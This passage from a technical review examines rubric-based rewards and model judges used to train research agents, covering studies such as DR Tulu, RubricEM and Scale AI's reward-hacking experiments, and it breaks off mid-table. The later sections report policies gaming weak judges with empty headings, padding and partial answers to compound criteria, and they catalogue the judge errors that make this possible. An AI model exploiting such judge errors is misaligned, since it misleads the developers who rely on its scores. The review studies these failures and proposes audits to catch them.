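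Both formulas used the same verdicts. Huang and colleagues' criteria form a tree with ten main branches, one for each direction the research could take. With a plain count, a branch with many criteria can dominate the score. The final formula calculates a breadth score, in which all ten branches count equally, and a depth score, which rewards following a chain of related facts and gives less credit for facts reached after a gap. It then takes the square root of their product, so a report weak in either one scores badly overall.

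The improvement may look larger than it is, both because Huang and colleagues compared several formulas on the same 72 reports and because the experts marked breadth and depth at the same time as overall quality, which could have led them to think of quality in those terms. But the plain count resembles the reward that most developers use for training, apart from the weights, and a correlation of 0.60 is poor for a judge whose individual verdicts were so accurate.

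More detailed criteria do not necessarily help either. Han and colleagues gave five judge models progressively more information and compared their scores for 45 reports with ratings from two experts per report. The last column shows how well the five judges agreed with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa for more than two graders.

| What the judges received | Spearman correlation with experts | Agreement among judges |
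|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall mark | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions of quality | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 101 detailed criteria | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| The criteria and expert guidance on the task | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Two experts, for comparison | 0.74 | – |

The detailed criteria didn't help, but the fall from 0.62 to 0.59 is too small, compared with the differences between the five judges, to show that they did harm. The 101 criteria are the same for every report and cover general matters such as whether it defines its scope. For the guidance, a specialist in the field lists what an adequate report on each question must contain, as statements that a judge can check. This makes the guidance very similar to the task-specific rubrics in ResearchRubrics or PRBench. Expert knowledge of the question improved the ranking, and a long list of general criteria could not replace it.

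Judges are less reliable when the material is original research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Newer models have not clearly improved. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

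Most rankings in this field average each agent's scores over many questions, which hides errors that matter in training. The two judges in *Autorubric* ranked the three agents in the same order overall, but they agreed on the full order for only 15 of 65 individual questions (23%, compared with 17% expected by chance). They agreed on the best report for 57% of the questions.

GRPO depends entirely on comparing rollouts for the same question. Rollouts from one policy are likely to resemble each other more than reports from three different companies do, which would make them even harder to rank. Larger groups and many updates reduce the effect of random errors, so training can still work. But a high correlation between two rankings of agents is weak evidence that a judge will identify the better rollouts.

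### Length, deletion and padding

Longer reports tend to get higher scores. Across questions, Sharma and colleagues found a correlation between length and score of 0.24 to 0.28 for Google's and OpenAI's agents, and a lower one for Perplexity's, whose reports are the shortest. A correlation of 0.28 means that length accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores. Part of the correlation may come from the questions, since some may lead to both longer reports and higher scores. *RubricAtlas* adjusted for differences between tasks and between agents and found that a 40% longer report still scored about 3 points higher out of 100 with one judge and 2 points higher with the other.

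These results could reflect either a bias toward length itself or the extra content in longer reports. That content can meet more criteria, and readers may value it. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to change the length without changing the content.

*RubricAtlas* tests whether padding changes a report's score, using 30 reports. One version of each report had 40% more text, taken from reports on unrelated subjects. Another repeated some of the report's own paragraphs. Compared with regrading the original, padding changed the score by 0 to 1.1 points on average, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. With 30 reports, though, the test could only rule out effects larger than about 3 points, so padding could still raise scores as much as the extra length of ordinary reports does.

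The padding was also cruder than what a policy would probably learn to write. Filler that stays on topic, such as restating the question in each section or listing considerations without discussing them, is more likely to get a "met" verdict, but *RubricAtlas* did not test it. A criterion against wordiness may not solve the problem, because in *Autorubric*'s chatbot test the judge recognised 70% of the answers labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long.

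Deleting the passages that answer a rubric question tests whether a judge's score for that question depends on them. *RubricAtlas* removed every passage that answered a given question, then had two judges grade the whole report again. On average, the score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Scores for questions that shared none of the deleted text changed by about 0.03, close to the change when the judges regraded an unaltered report. However, the score fell on only 20 of the 27 questions with one judge and 22 with the other. When a score does not fall, a developer should check what the judge is still giving credit for.

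### Auditing a judge before training

The studies above suggest the following procedure for an audit of 100 reports:

1. Choose 25 training questions and have the policy write four reports on each. Reports from commercial agents would be easier to get, but the judge will have to tell apart the policy's own rollouts. Set aside ten of the questions for a final check.
2. Ask two experts to rank the four reports on each question before they see the rubric. Then have each of them grade every criterion alone, without access to the judge's verdicts or reasoning. Keep these first verdicts, because any discussion between the experts will make them appear to agree more than they do.
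3. Run each candidate judge with the same prompt, and the same number of criteria per call, as in training. Repeat part of the grading three times to see how many verdicts change.
4. Compare judge-expert agreement with expert-expert agreement for each type of criterion. With 200 verdicts of one type and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 6 points, so small differences between judges mean little. Count wrong passes separately from wrong failures, since a policy can learn to exploit wrong passes.
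5. Calculate each report's total score twice, once from the experts' verdicts and once from the judge's, and compare both orders with the experts' rankings. If even the experts' verdicts give the wrong order, the criteria or weights are at fault. If only the judge's verdicts do, the developer needs a better judge or clearer instructions.
6. Edit some of the reports. Removing a required passage or changing a cited fact should lower the score. Adding repeated paragraphs or empty sentences on the topic should not raise it.
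7. Reword the criteria or the judge's prompt where necessary, then test the result on the ten questions set aside. Testing on the first 15 again would only show that the changes fit the errors already found.

A judge that passes this audit agrees with experts about reports the policy writes before training, but it may disagree with them about reports written after the policy has been optimized against the judge. Suppose that on one criterion the judge agrees with experts about 98 of 100 reports, and wrongly passes the other two because they have a heading on the topic with nothing useful beneath it. Training rewards these empty headings, so they become more common. Once half the reports have one, the judge is wrong about half the reports, even though it hasn't changed. Developers therefore need new expert verdicts at intervals during training, especially on the highest-scoring reports, where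 undeserved credit is most likely.

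## Running the training: DR Tulu and other research agents

DR Tulu-8B has the fullest public record of any research agent trained with rubric rewards. Shao and colleagues released the model, data, criteria and code, and reported what went wrong. Reinforcement learning ran on 16 GPUs for 70 days and generated about a million rollouts.

### Learning to search by imitation

If a policy can't yet search or cite properly, all its rollouts for a question will be poor, and comparing them teaches it little. Shao and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example rollouts token by token. They trained Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5 as the main teacher.

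Most of the questions for long reports came from two collections of real user queries, Search Arena for general topics and OpenScholar for science. A model rated each question from 1 to 5 for how much searching, planning and synthesis it required. Only 10% of the Search Arena questions and 20% of the OpenScholar ones passed. GPT-5 then answered them with search tools. A filter discarded rollouts with malformed searches or citations and, for questions with a known short answer, rollouts with the wrong answer. About 16,000 examples remained, roughly 10,000 with long reports and 6,000 with short answers.

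### One step of reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning used about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. About 5,000 came from Search Arena and OpenScholar. For each of these, a program used the question as a search query, and a model wrote criteria from the question and the search results. The other 4,000 came from *Rubrics as Rewards* and kept that dataset's criteria. These criteria stayed in use for the whole run. Each question also had a short list of criteria that changed during training, which is why Shao and colleagues use the term "evolving rubrics".

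In plain pseudocode, the procedure is:

```
before training, for each question:
    get its lasting criteria (from a search, or from the dataset)
    start an empty list of changing criteria

at each training step, for each of 32 questions:
    let the policy produce 8 rollouts, with real searches
    show the rubric writer the question, the 8 rollouts
        and all current criteria
    add any new criteria it writes to the changing list
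    have the judge score each report on every criterion
    combine the rubric score with the rewards for
        format, searching and citations
    compare each rollout's reward with the group's average
    delete changing criteria on which all 8 reports scored the same
    of the rest, keep the 5 whose scores vary most

then update the policy with GRPO and go to the next step
```

GPT-4.1 writes the new criteria, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini judges the reports. GPT-4.1 uses the search results as well as the reports, so a fact found in one rollout can become a criterion for all eight. Suppose the question is about corporate social responsibility reporting. In three rollouts the agent finds that the EU has replaced its 2014 directive, while in the other five it describes the old law as current. GPT-4.1 can add a criterion for the new law, and the three reports that mention it immediately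 score higher. A rubric written before training would reward them for this only if its author had known about the new law.

New criteria can also penalize faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which makes citations look accurate. In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey of a research field. Some of its answers contained irrelevant Python code, so the rubric writer added a penalty for it. Such code then became rarer than in a run with one fixed criterion.

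The deletion rule favours criteria that divide the group evenly, regardless of their importance. A criterion that four of eight reports meet has a standard deviation of 0.50, against 0.33 for one that a single report meets. If only one report invents a source, the criterion penalising this would therefore rank below a presentation criterion that half the reports meet. Erratic verdicts also spread the scores, so a criterion that the judge applies badly may survive. These weaknesses follow from the rule, but it is unclear how much they matter in practice.

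### Rewards for format, searching and citations

Three simpler rewards accompany the rubric score. The format reward gives 0.5 for marking off a final answer, 0.3 for including at least one citation and 0.2 for making at least one valid search. The format reward reached its maximum early in training. The search reward gives a third of a point per search, up to three searches, whether or not they find anything useful.

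The citation reward needs a judge. A model splits the report into claims and rates how well the cited excerpts support each one (1, 0.5 or 0) and whether they are relevant (1 or 0). It combines the two ratings in the same way that F1 combines precision and recall. Suppose a report makes three claims. Its sources fully support one, which scores 1, and partly support another, which scores 0.67. The last needs a citation but has none, so it scores 0. The average of these scores counts for 60% of the reward. The other 40% is the share of citations that point to an excerpt the agent really retrieved. If they all do, the reward is:

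**0.6 × (1 + 0.67 + 0) ÷ 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.73**

More than half of that comes simply from not inventing identifiers.

Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after step 650 because it had levelled off and its many model calls slowed training. To test the decision, they continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 both with and without the reward. The run without it averaged 61.2 on the four benchmarks, and the run with it averaged 60.6. They infer that the rubric drives the gains. But both runs had already trained on the citation reward for 650 steps, so the test shows only that the policy could then do without it for a while. In the main run, citations later deteriorated, so Shao and colleagues switched the reward back on for the last 650 steps.

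### What the training achieved

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B with search | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQAv2 | 57.2 | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 5.9 | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 46.3 | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 18.2 | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| Reported average | 31.9 | 53.9 | 65.6 |

SQAv2 tests reviews of scientific literature. The reported average after fine-tuning is 53.9, but the four scores above it average 54.5. Using the corrected average, reinforcement learning added about 11.1 points, not the 11.7 that the reported averages imply. Fine-tuning added 22.6 points, about twice as much, and used 136 GPU-hours instead of 27,000, but it depended on imitating a much stronger teacher.

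Half of the SQAv2 score measures whether citations are relevant and whether claims have the support they need. Citations account for about 11 of the 16 points that reinforcement learning added on this benchmark. SQAv2 is also why DR Tulu's average was slightly higher than OpenAI Deep Research's 64.9. OpenAI's product, which links to whole pages instead of excerpts, scored 79.6 on SQAv2 but was ahead by 1 to 3.5 points on the other three benchmarks. DR Tulu's result is still strong for an 8-billion-parameter model, especially since Shao and colleagues put its cost per question at about a fifth of a cent, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's product.

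By step 1,000, SQAv2 had risen by 13.5 points, but the other three benchmarks had risen by only 2.3 on average. From then until step 4,000, SQAv2 rose by another 2.5 and the others by 7.1. The policy seems to have learned to cite long before it learned to write reports that met many more criteria. A short experiment therefore mostly captures the improvement in citations.

Two other tests give some evidence that the policy didn't merely learn to score well with a rubric judge. On three sets of questions with known short answers, accuracy rose from 58.0% after fine-tuning to 61.3% after reinforcement learning, which included no such questions. Shao and colleagues also built a test of 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants from facts that medical geneticists had compiled. DR Tulu did much better on it than Qwen3-8B with search, although GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the experts'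 facts. GPT-4.1 graded the responses, but it compared them with answers that came from people.

### Which criteria helped

Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed criteria in runs of 500 steps, starting from an early fine-tuned version. The general rubric was the same for every question and covered comprehensiveness, thoroughness, factual accuracy and coherence. A model wrote the closed-book criteria for each question from its own knowledge and the search-based criteria from search results.

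| Criteria | SQAv2 | Average of the other three | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 48.5 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 46.3 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 48.0 | 56.7 |

The experiment provides only weak support for searching before writing criteria. Search-based criteria gave the best average, but all of the gain came from SQAv2. On the other three benchmarks, every version ended below its starting point, though scores fell least with search-based criteria. All three runs included the citation reward throughout, which probably explains much of the rise on SQAv2. The training questions were all scientific, which may have hurt results on HealthBench, and 500 steps is early, given how late the main run improved on these benchmarks.

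If searching does help, it probably does so by making the criteria more specific. By a model's count, 22% of the closed-book criteria stated a specific fact, compared with 56% of the search-based ones and 52% of those written during training. Nearly all the facts the model could check were correct.

Adding the changing criteria to the search-based ones raised the average of three benchmarks by up to 2 points over 2,500 steps, and the gap widened as training went on. This fits the idea that a fixed rubric gradually becomes less useful for training. The gain is modest given that it requires an extra call to GPT-4.1 on every question at every step, and comparing single runs can't show how much of it is due to chance. Both versions beat a control run with random rewards, so training with just any reward would not have produced their gains.

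### Weak judges and misleading rewards

Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the policy's own starting model. After 1,000 steps the average was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the run with GPT models. They conclude that the method doesn't depend on a strong judge. On the benchmarks other than SQAv2, however, the gain over the fine-tuned model was 0.8 points with the Qwen judge and 2.3 with the GPT judge. The small judge was good enough for training citation, but the run gives little evidence that it is good enough for training the other skills. Part of the difference may come from the rubric writer, because Qwen's shorter context had room only for the final reports and not the searches behind them.

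A higher training reward can also accompany a worse model. A run that started directly from Qwen3-8B, without fine-tuning, reached a higher training reward than the run that began with fine-tuning, but it scored far lower on the benchmarks and made many more searches. Shao and colleagues suggest several causes. The training judge differs from most of the benchmarks' judges, and the benchmarks' criteria cover things that the training criteria don't. A weak starting model may also write such uniformly poor reports that the judge distinguishes them by superficial features, which training then reinforces.

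Within a single run, or between runs from the same starting model, higher rewards usually went with better benchmark scores. A developer can use the reward to see whether the model is still improving during a run, but needs a separate test to compare runs from different starting models. The starting model's benchmark score doesn't always predict how well it will do after reinforcement learning. An extra round of fine-tuning on the model's best reports improved the starting model slightly, but left it worse on HealthBench and SQAv2 after reinforcement learning.

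### Giving credit to the right part of a rollout

DR Tulu's policy can make ten searches before it writes a report. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a muddled report counts against all of the searches. In mathematics or programming, a checker can sometimes mark the intermediate steps, but deciding whether a search was sensible takes as much judgement as grading the report.

In *RubricEM*, Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) have the judge score each stage of the work. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on rollouts from Gemini 3.1 Pro that plan, research, review and answer, always in that order. The plan includes the agent's own list of what a good report needs, and the review checks the evidence against that list. During reinforcement learning, Gemini 3 Flash compares the eight rollouts for a question, writes separate criteria for each stage and scores every stage from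 0 to 1. Its instructions allow it to take ideas from the agents' lists but not to reward an agent for following a weak plan.

Each stage then receives its own score plus a share of the scores that come after it, because a good plan should lead to good research. For the plan, the formula is:

**return = plan + 0.4 × research + 0.6 × review + 0.8 × answer**

The research stage gets its own score plus 0.4 × review and 0.8 × answer, and the review gets its own score plus 0.8 × answer. Suppose that a group had only two rollouts, X with a good plan and thorough research but a poor report, and Y the reverse:

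| Stage | X's score | Y's score | X's return | Y's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.86 | 1.52 |
| Research | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Review | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| Answer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

GRPO now compares the rollouts stage by stage. X's plan and searches become more probable, and so do Y's review and report. The two reviews have the same score, but Y's becomes more probable because a better report followed it. If only the report were rewarded, everything in X would become less probable.

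This works only if the judge can assess a plan on its merits. It sees the whole rollout, so it might give plans high marks just because they led to good reports. Li and colleagues tested for this by hiding the final report and scoring 265 rollouts again. The judge gave the same verdict on 89.9% of 2,045 criteria for the earlier stages, so most of its verdicts did not depend on seeing the report. The test doesn't show that the verdicts were right. Experts would have to read the plans and search logs to check that.

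RubricEM also trains the policy to write notes on its own rollouts. After each new question, the policy writes several sets of notes on what one of its rollouts did well or badly. The judge scores the notes for how useful they would be, and the policy trains on those scores. The best set goes into a store. When the same question returns three steps later, the policy sees its notes on that question, and for a new question it sees notes on two similar ones.

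Li and colleagues trained four versions from the same fine-tuned model for 600 steps each: DR Tulu's method, stage scores alone, notes alone, and both. On average, stage scores and notes each did better than DR Tulu's method, and the combination did best. This is the cleanest evidence that scoring by stage helps, but it rests on one run per version and 100 questions per benchmark. When Shao and colleagues ran another agent twice on the same HealthBench questions, its score on each question changed by 17 points on average. If RubricEM's agents vary as much, the standard error of a HealthBench average over 100 questions is about 1.5 points from that variation alone. The versions with notes also used extra computation, because the four versions had equal budgets only for the research rollouts.

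The full version trained for 1,400 steps and raised the average on four benchmarks from 49.2 after fine-tuning to 55.5. Li and colleagues compare this with 53.6 for DR Tulu, but that is DR Tulu after 1,900 steps of 4,000. The finished model does better:

| Benchmark | Judge | RubricEM | DR Tulu, 1,900 steps | DR Tulu, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT | 49.3 | 50.2 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | GPT | 74.5 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
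| DeepResearch Bench | Gemini | 47.8 | 43.4 | 45.4 |

RubricEM used 10,368 GPU-hours, well under half of DR Tulu's total, so it may still be the more efficient method. The two agents also used different search tools, which affects the comparison a good deal. Untrained Qwen3-8B scores 24.5 on HealthBench with RubricEM's tools and 5.9 with DR Tulu's. Each trained agent leads on the benchmarks whose judge comes from the same company as its own training judge. Three benchmarks are too few to rule out coincidence, but this is what one would expect if policies learn to produce what one company's judge models score highly.

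RubricEM's average score on questions with known short answers rose from 67.8 to 73.5 during reinforcement learning, although that stage of training again included no such questions. Most of the gain came from the hardest set, where the score rose from 37.0 to 53.0. These gains are harder to attribute to a judge's taste, because responses can be checked against the known answers.

### Rewarding a chain of evidence

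An agent can guess the correct answer, and a reward for the answer alone reinforces the guess. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) addresses this for questions with a single answer, using rubric rewards and C-GRPO, a variant of GRPO. Suppose an agent is asked for the birthplace of the architect who designed the museum that owns a certain painting. To answer properly, it has to identify the museum and the architect, which the question doesn't name. A model lists these "hidden entities" and turns the question into criteria: the museum owns the painting, the architect designed the museum, and the architect was born in the city given as the answer.

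The judge then makes three checks:

1. Did the agent name the hidden entities in the criterion? If any is missing, the criterion fails.
2. With the names filled in, do the agent's cited sources support the statement?
3. Does the statement connect, through the other supported statements, to the final answer?

The last check denies credit for a museum that owns a copy of the painting but is unrelated to the agent's answer. The reward is the share of criteria that pass all three checks, so an agent that only guesses the right city would earn nothing, even though a string match would give it full marks.

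Unlike RubricEM's stage scores, this reward gives one number for the whole rollout, so it doesn't identify which search deserves the credit. It still distinguishes a rollout that established two links of the chain from one that established none, even if both give the wrong answer. It would be hard to transfer to open reports, which have no single answer for the evidence to support. DR Tulu's citation reward checks each claim against its sources, but not whether the claims together support the report's conclusion.

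### When the judge learns too

In the runs described so far, the judge stays fixed even when the criteria change. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both policy and judge, on the theory that learning to evaluate reports also helps a model write them. In its method, SCORE, the model chooses weighted criteria for each question, writes several reports, then searches for evidence and scores them. The scores are used to train the model as a writer, and it is rewarded as a judge when the reports for a question reach similar conclusions. Every five steps, GPT-5.2 adjusts the rules for choosing criteria.

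The evaluation reward is risky because reports can agree by being vague or making the same mistake. When Zhu, Cai and colleagues froze the writing role and trained only the judging role, the model learned to choose superficial criteria that produced consistent text and discouraged citations.

The full method was also sensitive to the number of reports per question. With three, the reward barely improved. With eight, it improved, but with ten, training collapsed and the policy suddenly lost almost all variety in its output. Larger groups can work, since *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Zhu, Cai and colleagues suggest that more reports made both roles learn faster, so each drifted further before the other could correct it. Training also collapsed after a few rounds in Mei and colleagues' experiments, in which a policy wrote its own criteria.

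Zhu, Cai and colleagues tested two small models on DeepResearch Bench, each inside two existing agent programs:

| Model and agent program | Untrained | GRPO | DPO | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, open-deep-research | 27.0 | 23.4 | 26.1 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, open-deep-research | 31.9 | 32.7 | 33.9 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-researcher | 28.9 | 17.0 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, gpt-researcher | 32.0 | 30.0 | 35.9 | 35.9 |

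Ordinary GRPO made the model worse in three of the four cases, so DR Tulu's success may not carry over to other setups. These models were not trained inside either agent program, and they were not first fine-tuned on thousands of GPT-5 rollouts, as DR Tulu was. SCORE improved all four, but direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method, did almost as well with gpt-researcher. SCORE's advantage there was in its citations, which were valid far more often. GPT-5.2 helped steer the training and also graded the final reports, so the comparison needs an independent judge.

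### The gain that experts confirmed

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and then asked researchers whether the plans had improved. The model can't search, so it is not a full research agent, but its plans, like reports, have no answer key.

The training data came from published papers. For each paper, a model described the problem the paper addressed, without revealing the solution, and wrote criteria for a good plan. Another model selected the ten best criteria. The policy, an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 6,872 such problems from machine learning. A frozen copy of the policy judged its plans during training. The judge also saw a summary of the paper's solution, which made judging a plan easier than writing one. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part followed all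 seven general rules, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. A 750-word limit kept the policy from raising its score by writing more.

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare plans a model wrote before and after training for 100 problems. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgement. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% (± 5.3 points) of judgements. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9. The experts considered 84% of the machine-written criteria necessary for a good plan.

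The gains were uneven:

| Question to the experts | Share preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is more thorough and rigorous? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, without needless complexity? | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more complete but also more complicated. One of the seven rules called for saving cost and effort, but the training judge applied it poorly. It rated the plans as more economical as training went on, while Claude Sonnet 4, the reference judge, rated them as less economical. After about step 120, the training judge's overall scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with them. Because of this divergence, Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

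The experts preferred the trained model overall but often disagreed about individual pairs of plans. All three agreed on only 33 of the 100 problems, choosing the trained model 31 times. If each expert had independently picked the trained model with a probability of 70%, regardless of the problem, they would have agreed on about 37. Tied ratings may account for the shortfall. There is little sign that the experts agreed on which plan in a given pair was better, beyond their general preference for the trained model. When three leading models judged the same plans, kappa between their majority and the experts' was only 0.30, but this is weaker evidence against the models than it would be if the experts had reliably agreed among themselves.

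The next table shows who graded the gains in this section.

| Training | Reported gain | Graded by | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | about 11 points on four benchmarks | models | no |
| RubricEM | 6.3 points on four benchmarks | models | no |
| SCORE | 2.5 to 5.0 points on DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.2 | no |
| Plans for machine learning | preferred in 70% of judgements | 25 experts | yes |
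| Plans for medicine and other sciences | at least 10%, in relative terms | three models | no |

So none of the three research agents has been tested as the planning model was, with experts blindly comparing reports from before and after training. Some benchmarks use criteria from experts, such as HealthBench's physicians, so a gain on them is stronger evidence of improvement than a higher training reward, but a model still applies the criteria. A study like Goel and colleagues' would cost about $21,000 at $95 an hour, the average pay of Mercor's contractors.

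### What the laboratories disclose

The companies behind the best-known research agents have published little about how they reward reports, apart from the brief mention of rubrics and a model judge in OpenAI's system card. Li and colleagues describe the public documents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and Moonshot AI as mostly about imitation data and short questions with checkable answers. Their description of OpenAI is incomplete because they cite its product announcement and not the system card.

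Chinese developers have disclosed a little more. Li and colleagues place Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch among agents trained largely on questions with known answers. StepFun's 2025 report on its agent Step-DeepResearch describes using a model to judge reports during training, according to Zhu, Cai and colleagues.

Researchers at large American companies have published detailed methods, but for small open models. RubricEM, which comes partly from Google Cloud AI Research, and Meta's study of research plans both trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Neither paper indicates whether Google or Meta uses these rewards in its own products.

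## How trained models score higher without writing better

A policy can raise its rubric score in two ways without writing better reports. The judge may credit a criterion that the report doesn't meet, or the report may meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover, for example by adding six pages of loosely related material. A more accurate judge would fix only the first problem.

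Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, designed their experiments to measure the two separately.

### A weak judge and a strong one

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, using machine-written criteria from the RubricHub dataset. The model answered without searching. For each subject, they trained two policies, changing only the judge. One used GPT-4o-mini and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same criteria, but their grades were not used in training.

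Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority of the reference judges, on 1,000 questions per subject:

| Judge | Wrong passes, medicine | Wrong failures, medicine | Wrong passes, science | Wrong failures, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
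| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These figures are shares of all verdicts. The untrained policy met only about a quarter of the medical criteria, so GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed closer to 14% of the criteria that the policy's answers failed.

### Which new credits are undeserved

A rising reward can combine real improvement with undeserved credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what the policy had just gained. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. A new credit counted as incorrect only if all three reference judges rejected it:

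**exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject) ÷ (weight of all new credits)**

Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria, with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2. All three reference judges reject the criterion with a weight of 3 and one of those with a weight of 2. The rejected criteria account for 5 of the total weight of 12, so the exploitation rate is 42%. If one reference judge had accepted the criterion with a weight of 3, the rate would be 2/12, or 17%.

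With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

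The level of the exploitation rate is hard to interpret. If a policy didn't change and the judge's only errors were wrong passes that fell on different criteria each time, every new credit would be wrong, so the rate would be 100% even though the policy had learned nothing. The rate can also rise because genuine gains dwindle. In the weak-judge medical run, the reward according to the reference judges rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, so the policy did improve at first, and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's reward kept rising after step 250, which is a clearer sign of reward hacking than the exploitation rate, and a developer watching that reward would have seen no reason to stop.

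The pattern was similar on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. On 1,000 of its conversations, the weak-judge policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost 25% of its gain, but the scores they report give 19%. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

The reference judges are not clearly better than the strong training judge. On about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of 0.80, the three reference judges had 0.80 to 0.81, and GPT-4o-mini had 0.76. Counting only the reference judges' unanimous rejections did not improve agreement with the experts, since it also gave 0.80 or 0.81. Some of the 15–21% in the strong-judge run may therefore be ordinary disagreement between equally good judges. The rates are a lower bound, as Mahmoud and colleagues claim, only if a unanimous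 panel is rarely wrong. The difference between the two training judges' rates is more reliable than either rate alone.

In a second Scale AI study, *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a steeper decline. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the models' answers to other benchmarks every 20 steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, the score Claude gave on a hard subset of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, the benchmark of academic questions, the score Claude gave fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The model's reward on its training questions averaged about 95% late in that run.

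A judge that is always too strict or too lenient by the same amount couldn't make the two curves move in opposite directions. The late answers also looked worse. They were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the maximum length. Some were probably cut off, which would explain part of the fall.

### Three errors that judges make

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect credits from their four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence about why the training judge had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. Three broad types were about equally common. The examples below are invented, for a report on corporate social responsibility:

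| Error | Share | The criterion requires | The report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36% | a group that reads narrow reports, and why it reads them | "Investors are the main readers." |
| Inferring what the report doesn't state | 35% | a statement that the EU has replaced its 2014 directive | a description of the newer directive, with no mention of the old one |
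| Mistaking a related topic or idea for the claim | 29% | that the GRI standards cover a company's effects on people and the environment | "Many large companies use the GRI standards." |

In each case the judge marks the criterion as met even though the report lacks what the criterion asks for. The second error is the most forgivable, since a reader who knows the subject could make the same inference. But the policy then earns no extra reward for writing the missing sentence, and a reader who doesn't know the subject won't learn that the old law is no longer in force.

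The most common specific error, at 33% of all cases, was skipping one half of a two-part criterion. The judge already had instructions to pass a criterion only if every part was met. In DeepRubric, Zhu and colleagues similarly addressed the third error by instructing the judge not to reward "merely mentioning related topics". Such instructions may help, but the first case shows that a weak judge can fail to follow them, so splitting compound criteria before training is safer.

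The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect limits of checking rubrics in general, not the weaknesses of one model. Their method may exaggerate the similarity, though, because they told GPT-5.4 to describe each failure without mentioning its subject matter. That would hide differences between, say, medical and scientific mistakes.

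### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against answers from the untrained model. The three reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared whole answers without it. Because the same judges produced both results, a more accurate training judge would not have closed the gap between rubric scores and overall preferences.

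The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7. The last column gives the change for the same policy on HealthBench questions:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
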